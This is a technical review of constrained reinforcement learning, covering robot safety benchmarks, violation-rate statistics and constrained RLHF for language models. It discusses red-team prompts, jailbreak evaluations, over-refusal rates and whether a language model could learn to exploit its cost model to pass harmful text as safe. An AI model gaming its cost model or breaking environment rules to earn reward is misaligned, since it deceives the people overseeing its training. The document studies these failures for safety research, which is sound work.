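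Both benchmarks leave out much of what makes real harm hard to manage. With the default cost, driving through a painted hazard circle counts as much as hitting a moving object, even though the circle has no physical effect on the robot. The cost signal is always correct, whereas real detectors miss things. Agents also train and test on layouts drawn from the same distribution, although Ray and colleagues note that users could choose different distributions for each. *Safety-Gymnasium* acknowledges that it doesn't fully cover constraints that arise when people and machines work together, and that its results may not carry over to complex real applications.

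### What the limit does to the result

Most studies report results at a single cost limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied how results change with the limit. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the point robot and four with a speed limit for walking or running robots. On each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed penalty weights on cost, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They did ten training runs per weight, each with a different random seed.

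They then compared three ways of setting the penalty weight, at two constraint limits per task. The first used a fixed weight taken from the results of the first experiment. The second used the ordinary gradient rule, which adjusts the weight in proportion to the violation. The third used PID control with the derivative gain set to zero. In total, they did 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours.

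Plotting return against cost for the 25 penalty weights gives an estimate of the Pareto frontier. Its shape differed between tasks. In PointCircle, where the robot earns reward for circling inside a strip, return fell steeply as cost dropped below about 20 but increased little as cost rose above 20. In PointButton, the frontier was roughly a straight line. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

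The Hopper curve can't be the true frontier. Because policies can be mixed, every point on the straight line between two achievable points is achievable, so a true frontier never gets steeper as the cost rises. Either PPO failed to find the best policies at some prices, or the averaging and smoothing bent the curve. The plotted frontiers are estimates of what PPO reaches with a fixed price, and a better algorithm might lie above them. (In a small test on PointCircle, a different base algorithm, SAC, produced a differently shaped and lower curve.)

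The table gives the average return over the last 5% of training, with the average cost in brackets. A dagger marks costs over the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed price | Gradient rule | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5†) |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5†) | 22.8 (25.5†) | 24.7 (30.8†) |
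| PointButton | 10 | 0.3 (11.4†) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6†) |
| PointButton | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7†) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| PointPush | 10 | 0.9 (11.9†) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7†) |
| PointPush | 25 | 5.0 (28.1†) | 4.4 (25.4†) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6†) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.9†) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8†) |
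| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410.2†) | 3,400 (381.7) | 4,089 (417.8†) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (283.8) | 2,940 (315.4) | 3,366 (387.0) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8†) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506.3†) | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) |

In PointGoal with the gradient rule, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return from 22.8 to 6.6, a loss of 71%. The return fell by about one unit for each unsafe step avoided. PID control had a return of 22.3 at the limit of 10, but its cost was 27.5, almost three times the limit. In PointCircle, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 barely changed the return.

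Counting only results within the limit, the gradient rule had the highest return in seven of the sixteen rows, PID control in six and the fixed penalty in two. In the remaining row, PointGoal at a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. In the four point-robot tasks, the ranking depended on the limit. The gradient rule was best in three tasks at 10 and in none at 25, and PID control was best in none at 10 and in three at 25.

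Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, the one they consider most common, so their comparison is weaker evidence about PID control in general than about that setting. They recommend testing every task at two or three limits, including at least one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal, and 50 and 150 for PointButton. They don't suggest the customary 25 for any task.

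Raising a limit can't lower the best possible return, because any policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets one of 400. Yet when the limit in the table rises from 25 to 400, the return in Ant falls from 3,387 to 2,727 with the gradient rule and from 3,332 to 2,204 with PID control. Training must have failed to find good policies in at least some of those runs, so part of the lost performance comes from the algorithm, not the constraint. Readers can apply the same check to other papers.

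### Return and cost together

A low cost can be misleading without the return and an unconstrained baseline, because a robot that stands still meets every limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that PPO-Lagrangian has zero cost when the Doggo robot has to reach goals among hazards, but only 5% of unconstrained PPO's return.

Ray and colleagues report their results as fractions of unconstrained PPO's results, averaged over the 18 constrained environments with three seeds each. In the table, excess cost is how far the average cost exceeds the limit of 25 at the end of training, and the cost rate is the share of all training steps that were unsafe. TRPO is a trust region algorithm.

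| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but stayed well over the limit, which contradicts the 2017 experiments. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder. They also left out the cost padding used in the 2017 version. On Doggo alone, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.00.

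One proposed rule ranks any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it. Under this ranking, a Doggo that never leaves its starting point beats one trained with CPO. The ranking also gives too much weight to tiny excesses. In PointGoal with a limit of 25, the average cost was 25.52 for the gradient rule and 30.84 for PID control, and both count as failures. Since the best policies use up their limit, ordinary noise will put many good ones slightly over it. Reporting the size of the excess with its standard error is more informative.

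An agent can lose return because of the constraint or because of poor training, and comparing it with an unconstrained baseline shows only the total loss. In the invented two-route problem, the unconstrained agent earns 10 and the best policy under a limit of 0.25 visits earns 7. If a trained agent earns 6.5, the constraint accounts for 3 of the lost 3.5 and poor training for the other 0.5. A better algorithm could recover only that 0.5. In large problems, the best return possible under the limit is unknown, so an estimated frontier like Spoor and colleagues' is the best available substitute.

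Human performance is another useful reference point. Yu and colleagues tested their method on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees only a first-person camera view. The cost limit was 5 in three of the games and 50 in the others. In six of 18 settings, the method earned a higher average reward than the human baseline and kept its average cost within the limit. In four of those six, its average cost was also lower than the human baseline's.

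### Costs during training

If an agent learns on real equipment, the harm it does while learning counts as much as the harm it does afterwards. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. It includes every unsafe step, and designers can compare it across runs of different lengths. With 1,000 steps per episode, a cost limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

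Averaging over a long run can hide early violations, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the agent at the fork begins by choosing at random and makes 375 visits in its first 1,000 episodes, a rate of 0.375 per episode. If it then trains for another 9,000 episodes at exactly the limit of 0.25, its overall rate is 0.2625, close to the limit. Reporting the total number of violations as well avoids this problem.

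The cost rate also doesn't distinguish a steady agent from one that swings. At the fork, an agent that always takes the short route in every fourth round and the long route in the others has the same rate as one that settles on the best mixture. *CSPO* adds three measures that show the difference:

- Violation frequency is the share of training rounds in which the average cost is over the limit.
- Time to safety is the number of rounds between the start of a violation and the return to the limit.
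- Reward preservation compares the return during a recovery with the return when the violation began.

*CSPO* measures violation frequency only over the rounds after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when an untrained agent does the most damage. That is reasonable for studying oscillation but not for judging whether an agent can learn on a real machine. The measure also depends on the number of episodes per round. If a policy at the fork takes the short route exactly 25% of the time and the program estimates its cost from 100 episodes, about 45% of rounds will show a cost over the limit, although the policy is feasible.

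### Spread across runs and episodes

An average cost near the limit of 25 can hide runs and episodes with much higher costs. In PointGoal, OmniSafe reports an average cost of 25.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, with a standard deviation of 35.0. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some results were far above the limit.

Averaging cost over tasks hides even more. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit in the speed-limited tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averages 98% of the limit over the six tasks, but it is 2.4 times the limit in the Humanoid task.

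OmniSafe lists a cost of 59.6 for the same algorithm and robot, with a standard deviation of 117.4. Four training runs with no cost and one with a cost of about 300 would give almost exactly those figures, though other patterns would too. If that is what happened, most designers who trained this robot would get an agent with no violations, one in five would get a very dangerous one, and neither kind of agent would have a cost near 59.6.

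*CSPO* reports interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results. This is sensible for returns, because one unusual run has less influence, but for costs it discards the runs that matter most. If one run in five is bad and the other four have zero cost, the interquartile mean is zero. A table of costs should therefore include the worst run and the share of episodes over the limit alongside any average.

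The same algorithm can give different results in different implementations. *Safety-Gymnasium* compares three implementations of CPO in PointButton, where the agent presses buttons among hazards. They earned 12%, 70% and 3% of PPO's return, with costs of 1.6, 3.0 and 3.3 times the limit. A new method that outperforms one implementation of CPO may therefore not outperform the others.

### How many clean episodes are enough

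When violations are rare, an average over a few episodes says very little. Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent test episodes without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per episode is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

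If an agent commits no violations in n independent test episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
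| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At 1,000 steps each, 30,000 test episodes take 30 million steps, which is less than a single training run in Spoor and colleagues' study. There is therefore little excuse for testing less in a simulator. On a physical robot with one-minute episodes, the same test would take 500 hours.

The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ with one violation and $6.3/n$ with two, so the same claim then needs about 47,000 or 63,000 episodes. The tester should fix the number of episodes beforehand, because someone who restarts the count after each violation will eventually get a clean record from a bad agent. An agent that violates the rule once in 10,000 episodes on average has a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-episode test, but a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

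An agent's true violation rate also has to be far below the claimed rate for it to pass reliably. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the claim is correct, but the agent fails the test 78% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it still fails 26% of the time.

The bound applies only to the policy that was tested. To judge the training method, the tester has to count how many training runs produce a policy that meets the limit. Even if all ten seeds do, the probability that the next run produces one that doesn't could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This is a good reason to test the final policy before using it, whatever the published results for the algorithm.

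Testers can run fewer episodes by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose violations happen only when a person steps out in front of the robot, which occurs in 1% of episodes. If the violation rate in those episodes is below 1%, the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000, and showing this takes only about 300 such episodes without a violation. But the calculation depends on the designer's assumption that nothing else causes violations, which these tests can't check.

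### Tests under changed conditions

The rule of three assumes that the test episodes resemble the ones the agent will meet in use. For example, the robot whose filter starts braking 2.1 m from a wall passes every test with good brakes but crashes once the brakes are worn.

The useful figure for this robot is the largest change it can tolerate. It normally needs 2 m to stop, and it can lose about 4.8% of its braking before it breaks the limit. A tester can find such a figure by changing one property at a time until the agent fails.

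These tests are especially important after constrained training, which tends to leave a policy exactly at its limit. At the fork, the best policy visits the forbidden state in 25% of episodes on average. If the agent starts to slip on 1% of its trips along the long route, the average rises to 25.75% and the policy is no longer feasible, even though the agent's choices haven't changed.

The benchmark *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets a tester disturb a robot's control inputs, the measurements of its state, and inertial properties such as its mass. The disturbances are repeatable, so different methods, including those from traditional control engineering, can be tested under the same ones. The CBF-RL experiments used random disturbances for a similar purpose.

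Ray and colleagues suggest two further tests with Safety Gym. One changes the safety requirements but not the task, for instance by moving an agent from the first level of hazards to the second, to see how quickly it adapts. The other changes only the task, since the agent may forget how to avoid hazards while it learns the new one.

### Legged robots, simulated and physical

The comparison with reward-only training is clearest for walking and running robots, because they earn reward for going fast and incur cost for breaking the speed limit. The figures below come from OmniSafe, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps.

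| Simulated robot | PPO: return (cost) | PPO-Lagrangian: return (cost) | Share of return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,978 (958) | 3,262 (12) | 55% |
| HalfCheetah | 6,922 (919) | 2,946 (3) | 43% |
| Hopper | 2,337 (550) | 962 (14) | 41% |
| Humanoid | 9,116 (960) | 6,624 (6) | 73% |
| Walker2d | 6,240 (903) | 2,982 (13) | 48% |

Robots trained on reward alone broke the speed limit in most steps, and four of the five did so in over 90% of steps. Constrained training brought the cost below its limit of 25 for all five robots but reduced their return by 27% to 59%. Even a perfect algorithm would lose much of that return, because a slower robot earns less. But the costs were well below 25, so the agents were probably more cautious than the cost limit required.

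There is much less evidence from physical machines. The demonstration of CBF-RL on a real humanoid shows that such a policy can work on hardware, but it includes no violation rate. The race car in the experiments by Vignola and colleagues learned for 225 episodes. Even if none of them exceeded the limit, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about 1.3%, and the policy was changing from one episode to the next.

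Constrained and reward-only training are hard to compare fairly on hardware, because the reward-only policy has to run on the same robot and is likely to damage it. One solution is to set the limit well within what the robot can withstand, as in the simulated hands whose finger joint may use only half its range. The reward-only policy can then exceed the limit thousands of times without damaging the robot, and both policies can run for enough episodes to give a meaningful violation rate.

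## Constrained training of language models

Developers of chat models usually finish training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single preference label mixes helpfulness with harm, so a harmful response can still score well if it is helpful enough. Constrained training measures helpfulness with the reward and harm with a separate cost, and sets a limit on the cost.

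### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, so it fits the usual framework. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) sets the problem up this way. The next state is the old text with one token added, so an agent that only writes text has no unknown dynamics to explore until a user or a tool replies. The cost function is harder to define. No sensor detects harm in a paragraph, and nobody can list every harmful paragraph in advance, so a second model has to learn the cost from human judgements.

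The cost model reads a prompt and a complete response and outputs a score, which by common convention is above 0 for harmful responses and below 0 for harmless ones. A natural way to forbid harmful responses is to require every response to score at most 0. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) first states the problem in that form, then limits the average score instead, because a training program can't check every response the model might give.

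Replacing a count of visits to forbidden states with a learned score matters more for language models than for robots. If the cost is a count of visits, limiting its average to zero bans those states entirely. A learned score can be negative, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses score −5 and 10% score +10, the average is −3.5, which meets a limit of −3 even though one response in ten is harmful. A designer who wants to limit the share of harmful responses could convert the score to an indicator cost, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

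### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues were the first, as far as they knew, to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Annotators first marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

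Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). In *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset of the same design, the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safety label, which is another reason to separate the two.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which annotators ranked $y_1$ as more harmful than $y_2$, its loss is

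$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The ranking term orders the responses. The label terms fix the zero point, so that a positive score means harm.

The language model then trains with PPO on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the model it started from. The price $\lambda$ changes by an unusual rule:

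$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat J_C-d)$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is a moving average of the cost scores and $d$ is the cost limit. The Lagrange multiplier can never reach zero, and it changes very slowly when it is small. With $\alpha=0.04$ (used in the later rounds) and an average cost 2 above the limit, the multiplier takes about 110 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1. The ordinary rule with the same step size would take 12. So if the multiplier shrinks during a long period with little harm, the model is poorly protected if harm returns. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that take images as well as text.

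Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers (red teaming) and added the successful ones to the data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness rose, so the model didn't produce fewer harmful responses simply by refusing everything.

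The Safe RLHF paper also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The models with extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and GPT-4 still judged the models with weights of 1 and 2 worse than the Safe RLHF model. This is weaker evidence for adjusting the weight during training than it seems, because with a KL penalty, each weight has a single best policy, as in the example of a prior at the fork. A fixed weight at the right value should therefore give the same model. The experiment mostly shows that the right value is hard to find by testing only seven.

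### A limit with a stated confidence

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, holds out some of the prompts and trains on the rest. To give the model a good chance of passing, training uses a deliberately strict constraint, which applies the limit to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. HC-RLHF then scores the model's responses to the held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on their average cost. It returns the model if the bound is at most 0, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

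Suppose 4,000 held-out responses have an average cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 4. At 90% confidence the upper bound is $-0.10+1.28\times4/\sqrt{4000}\approx-0.02$, which is below the limit of 0, so the model passes. It would fail with an average of −0.05. By the theorem, the method returns a model over the limit with probability at most 10%, provided the average is roughly normally distributed and users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

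In 30 trials with the smallest model, no returned model exceeded the limit. By the clean-record formula for test episodes, the failure rate is therefore below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which narrowly supports the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF exceeded the limits of −9 and −12.

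A deeper problem is that Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on the rankings alone, dropping the label terms. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the rankings unchanged, so nothing in that training makes 0 the border between harmless and harmful. The confidence bound is statistically sound, but it applies to a score whose zero point is arbitrary.

### A fixed penalty on the excess

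Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, go back to a fixed price, but charge it only on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The guarantee takes two lines. The best policy for this objective scores at least as well as the best feasible policy, which pays no penalty, so the penalty it pays can't exceed the extra reward it earns. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the excess cost is therefore at most $2R/\lambda$. (Pandit and colleagues state the bound as $R/\lambda$, which is correct if no reward is negative.)

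In the invented two-route problem, this penalty can make the quarter mixture the only best policy, which a penalty per visit couldn't do. The objective is $6+4p-\lambda\max(0,p-0.25)$, which rises until $p=0.25$ and then falls for any $\lambda$ above 4. Setting $\lambda$ to 5 or 50 therefore gives the same best policy, with a return of 7. $\lambda$ still has to exceed the right penalty per visit, so 5 would be too small if the short route earned 20, but a larger value than necessary is harmless in theory.

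During training, the program has to estimate the average cost from a batch, and the penalty switches fully on or off as the estimate crosses the limit. A large $\lambda$ therefore causes large jumps near the limit, which is where the best policy lies. Despite the word "certifiable", the limit applies only to the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

The table compares both successors with Safe RLHF. Each cell gives the share of prompts on which judges preferred the newer method, saw a tie, or preferred Safe RLHF.

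| Method | Judge | Prompts | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | GPT-4 | 100 | 46% / 25% / 29% | 55% / 15% / 30% |
| CS-RLHF | people | 1,172 | 58% / 3% / 39% | 51% / 6% / 43% |

Both methods do better on both measures, though the harmlessness result for HC-RLHF is only about two standard errors from an even split. CS-RLHF also changes the cost model, so its result doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributes.

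### Preference training without separate scoring models

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids training a reward model by computing the reward from the policy. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, here with weight $\beta$, implies that the reward of a response $y$ equals $\beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. DPO substitutes this expression into the formula for human preferences and trains the policy directly on the human comparisons.

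DPO doesn't carry over directly to constraints, because no annotator has ranked responses by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) presents a two-stage method that avoids the need for such rankings.

1. They train one model with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness rankings.
2. They train a second model on the harm rankings. Wherever the formula needs the reward, they read it off the first model.
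3. They adjust $\lambda$ and repeat the second stage.

This method needs two trained models instead of three, and a developer who already has a helpful model can skip the first stage. Du and colleagues report that it beats SACPO, an earlier method that requires the right weight on the safety constraint to be set in advance, and roughly matches SACPO's variant P-SACPO. SafeDPO trains a single model after reversing any pair where annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Du and colleagues report that it performs significantly worse than their method.

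### A limit for every prompt

A model can have a high average refusal rate and still fail every time on some prompts. If it always refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and always answers the other five, its average refusal rate is 95%, but anyone who finds one of the five gets the harmful answer on every try.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own constraint. The probability of refusing must be above a minimum for every harmful prompt and below a maximum for every harmless one. Training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model while meeting these constraints. Each example has its own penalty weight, which rises as long as that example violates its constraint. The weight on a mislabelled prompt could grow indefinitely, so the method allows individual constraints to be violated, with a penalty that grows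 with the square of the violation.

The method of Hounie and colleagues addresses over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests, most directly, because its limits treat over-refusal as a violation like any other. They report fewer large violations with little loss of performance on small language models. The method uses supervised training, not reinforcement learning, and its limits cover only the prompts in the training set, so a harmful request worded differently has no constraint of its own.

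### Applying the constraint when text is generated

Retraining a model for each new limit takes a lot of compute. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) keep the model frozen and search only for $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of cost. For any $\lambda$, the earlier formula for combining a prior with a penalty on cost gives the best policy, and that policy's average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. A program can therefore find $\lambda$ by binary search, using a few sampled responses to a small set of prompts. The system then ranks candidate responses by $r-\lambda c$. With Best-of-$N$, it draws $N$ responses and returns the highest-scoring one.

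The paper describes the resulting Lagrange multiplier as exact for methods that sample whole responses and as a rule of thumb for methods that steer token by token, but "exact" is too strong for Best-of-$N$. Suppose the frozen model gives a harmful answer, with reward 2 and cost 1, 20% of the time, and otherwise a harmless one, with reward 1 and cost −1. With $\beta=1$ and an average cost limit of −0.9, which allows 5% harmful answers, the correct multiplier is about 1.28. The harmless answer then scores higher, so Best-of-$N$ returns a harmful one only if all $N$ candidates are harmful, which happens 20% of the time for $N=1$, 4% for $N=2$ and 0.16% for $N=4$. The harm rate therefore depends on $N$ and hardly at all on the multiplier.

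In the experiments, Best-of-$N$ did best among the methods that leave the model frozen and came close to methods that fine-tune it.

### Agents that use tools

An agent that books flights, edits files or runs code can do real damage, such as deleting a database or emailing the wrong person. In one respect, detecting this damage should be easier than judging text, because a program can check whether a file still exists. However, there seems to be no well-documented result in which researchers trained a general tool-using agent with a separate cost on such outcomes and reported both violations and task success. The field is moving fast, so one may exist, but the closest published work does only part of this.

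- *AgentBoundary* (2026) measures the right thing but doesn't train on it. A hidden judge checks the state of the system after each action and reports task success, forbidden side effects and over-refusal separately. It also counts side effects that the agent proposed but didn't carry out.
- *SENTINEL* (2026) trains tool-using agents by reinforcement learning, with a single reward that checks both the user's request and the rules of the environment. If that check is pass-or-fail, an agent that breaks a rule earns the same 0 as one that stops and asks for help, so on a task it can't complete honestly the agent has no reason to avoid the violation.
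- *LCO* (2026) uses constraints for agents, but a language model judges the record of the agent's actions, and the environment's replies are simulated.
- *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes removing every rule-breaking run before comparing the rest on usefulness. An agent that sends private source code to an outside tool and gets a better patch would then earn no credit for the patch. This is a proposal about how to train, not a result.

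Hounie and colleagues apply their per-example limits to tool use, but the limits cover only whether the model correctly chooses to call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or say that the tool it needs is missing, not what the call does.

The evidence from robots is better. SafeVLA applies constrained training to models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), SafeVLA lowered the total safety cost while maintaining task success, and some of the results carried over to a real robot. Methods of this kind guarantee nothing about a single run, according to the same survey. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains similar models inside a learned simulator to avoid collisions during training. It counts a run as a success only if the robot completes the task without any collision, a measure that would also suit software agents.

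### Can training exploit the cost model?

Every method above depends on its cost model, and cost models make mistakes. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 95.6% of held-out responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% in the second, after they added the red-team prompts to the data. The language model is trained to get low scores from the cost model, so it could learn to write harmful text that still scores low.

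Pandit and colleagues tested the cost model from Safe RLHF on the responses of two language models to 1,000 prompts. They also tested their own cost model, a classifier trained on 2,500 hand-labelled examples, including harmless responses that contained alarming words. Human experts then checked the responses that each cost model had classified as safe.

| Responses from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed |
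|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 |

The older cost model's main fault was flagging harmless responses. Experts confirmed 714 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, but the cost model had passed only 86 of them, so it wrongly flagged at least 628. Sensitive words seem to trigger these errors. It even flagged a refusal that called the requested act "dangerous and unethical".

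Pandit and colleagues argue that some harmless responses score above 0 because the rankings outweigh the safety labels, since five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. That doesn't follow from the loss that Dai and colleagues give, which includes the labels of both responses in every comparison, so ten comparisons come with twenty label terms. If the rankings and labels are consistent, the best fit keeps every harmless response below 0. A more likely explanation is a shortage of harmless training examples that contain alarming words.

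False alarms had only a small effect on the trained model, though they should make a model refuse too much. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, human judges counted 29 wrong refusals (11.6%) from the Safe RLHF model and 25 (10%) from the CS-RLHF model, a difference within sampling error. The CS-RLHF model correctly refused 191 of the harmful prompts, and the Safe RLHF model refused 179.

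The table also allows a rough test for exploitation. If a language model had learned to exploit errors in the cost model it trained against, that cost model's "safe" verdicts should be less reliable on its responses than on another model's. Experts agreed with 93.8% of the CS-RLHF cost model's "safe" verdicts on its own language model's responses and 90.8% on the other model's. This shows no sign of exploitation, although the CS-RLHF responses were also safer to begin with, which raises the first figure. The fall to 2.45% harmful responses in Dai and colleagues' experiment is also evidence against exploitation, because people judged those responses.

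Both results come from 7-billion-parameter models trained under a KL penalty, which limits how far training can search for the cost model's errors. Stronger optimisation does find them, as the safety-hacking experiments described earlier showed with up to 256 candidates. Some published comparisons can't detect this problem. Pandit and colleagues report that CS-RLHF gave safe responses to 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, against 22 for Safe RLHF, but the judge was the same cost model that CS-RLHF trained against. The held-out test in HC-RLHF has the same weakness.

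Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, propose training against the worst objective within some distance of the one the designer wrote. If the cost model's score is never wrong by more than 1, this amounts to lowering the limit by 1. But the designer has to state the distance beforehand, and a cost model that misses a new kind of attack may be wrong by any amount.

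A safeguard that takes less work is to have people judge a sample of the final model's responses. If none of n responses is harmful, the rule of three puts the harm rate on similar prompts below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover the different prompts that attackers choose, so Dai and colleagues collected new attacks and retrained the cost model in each round.
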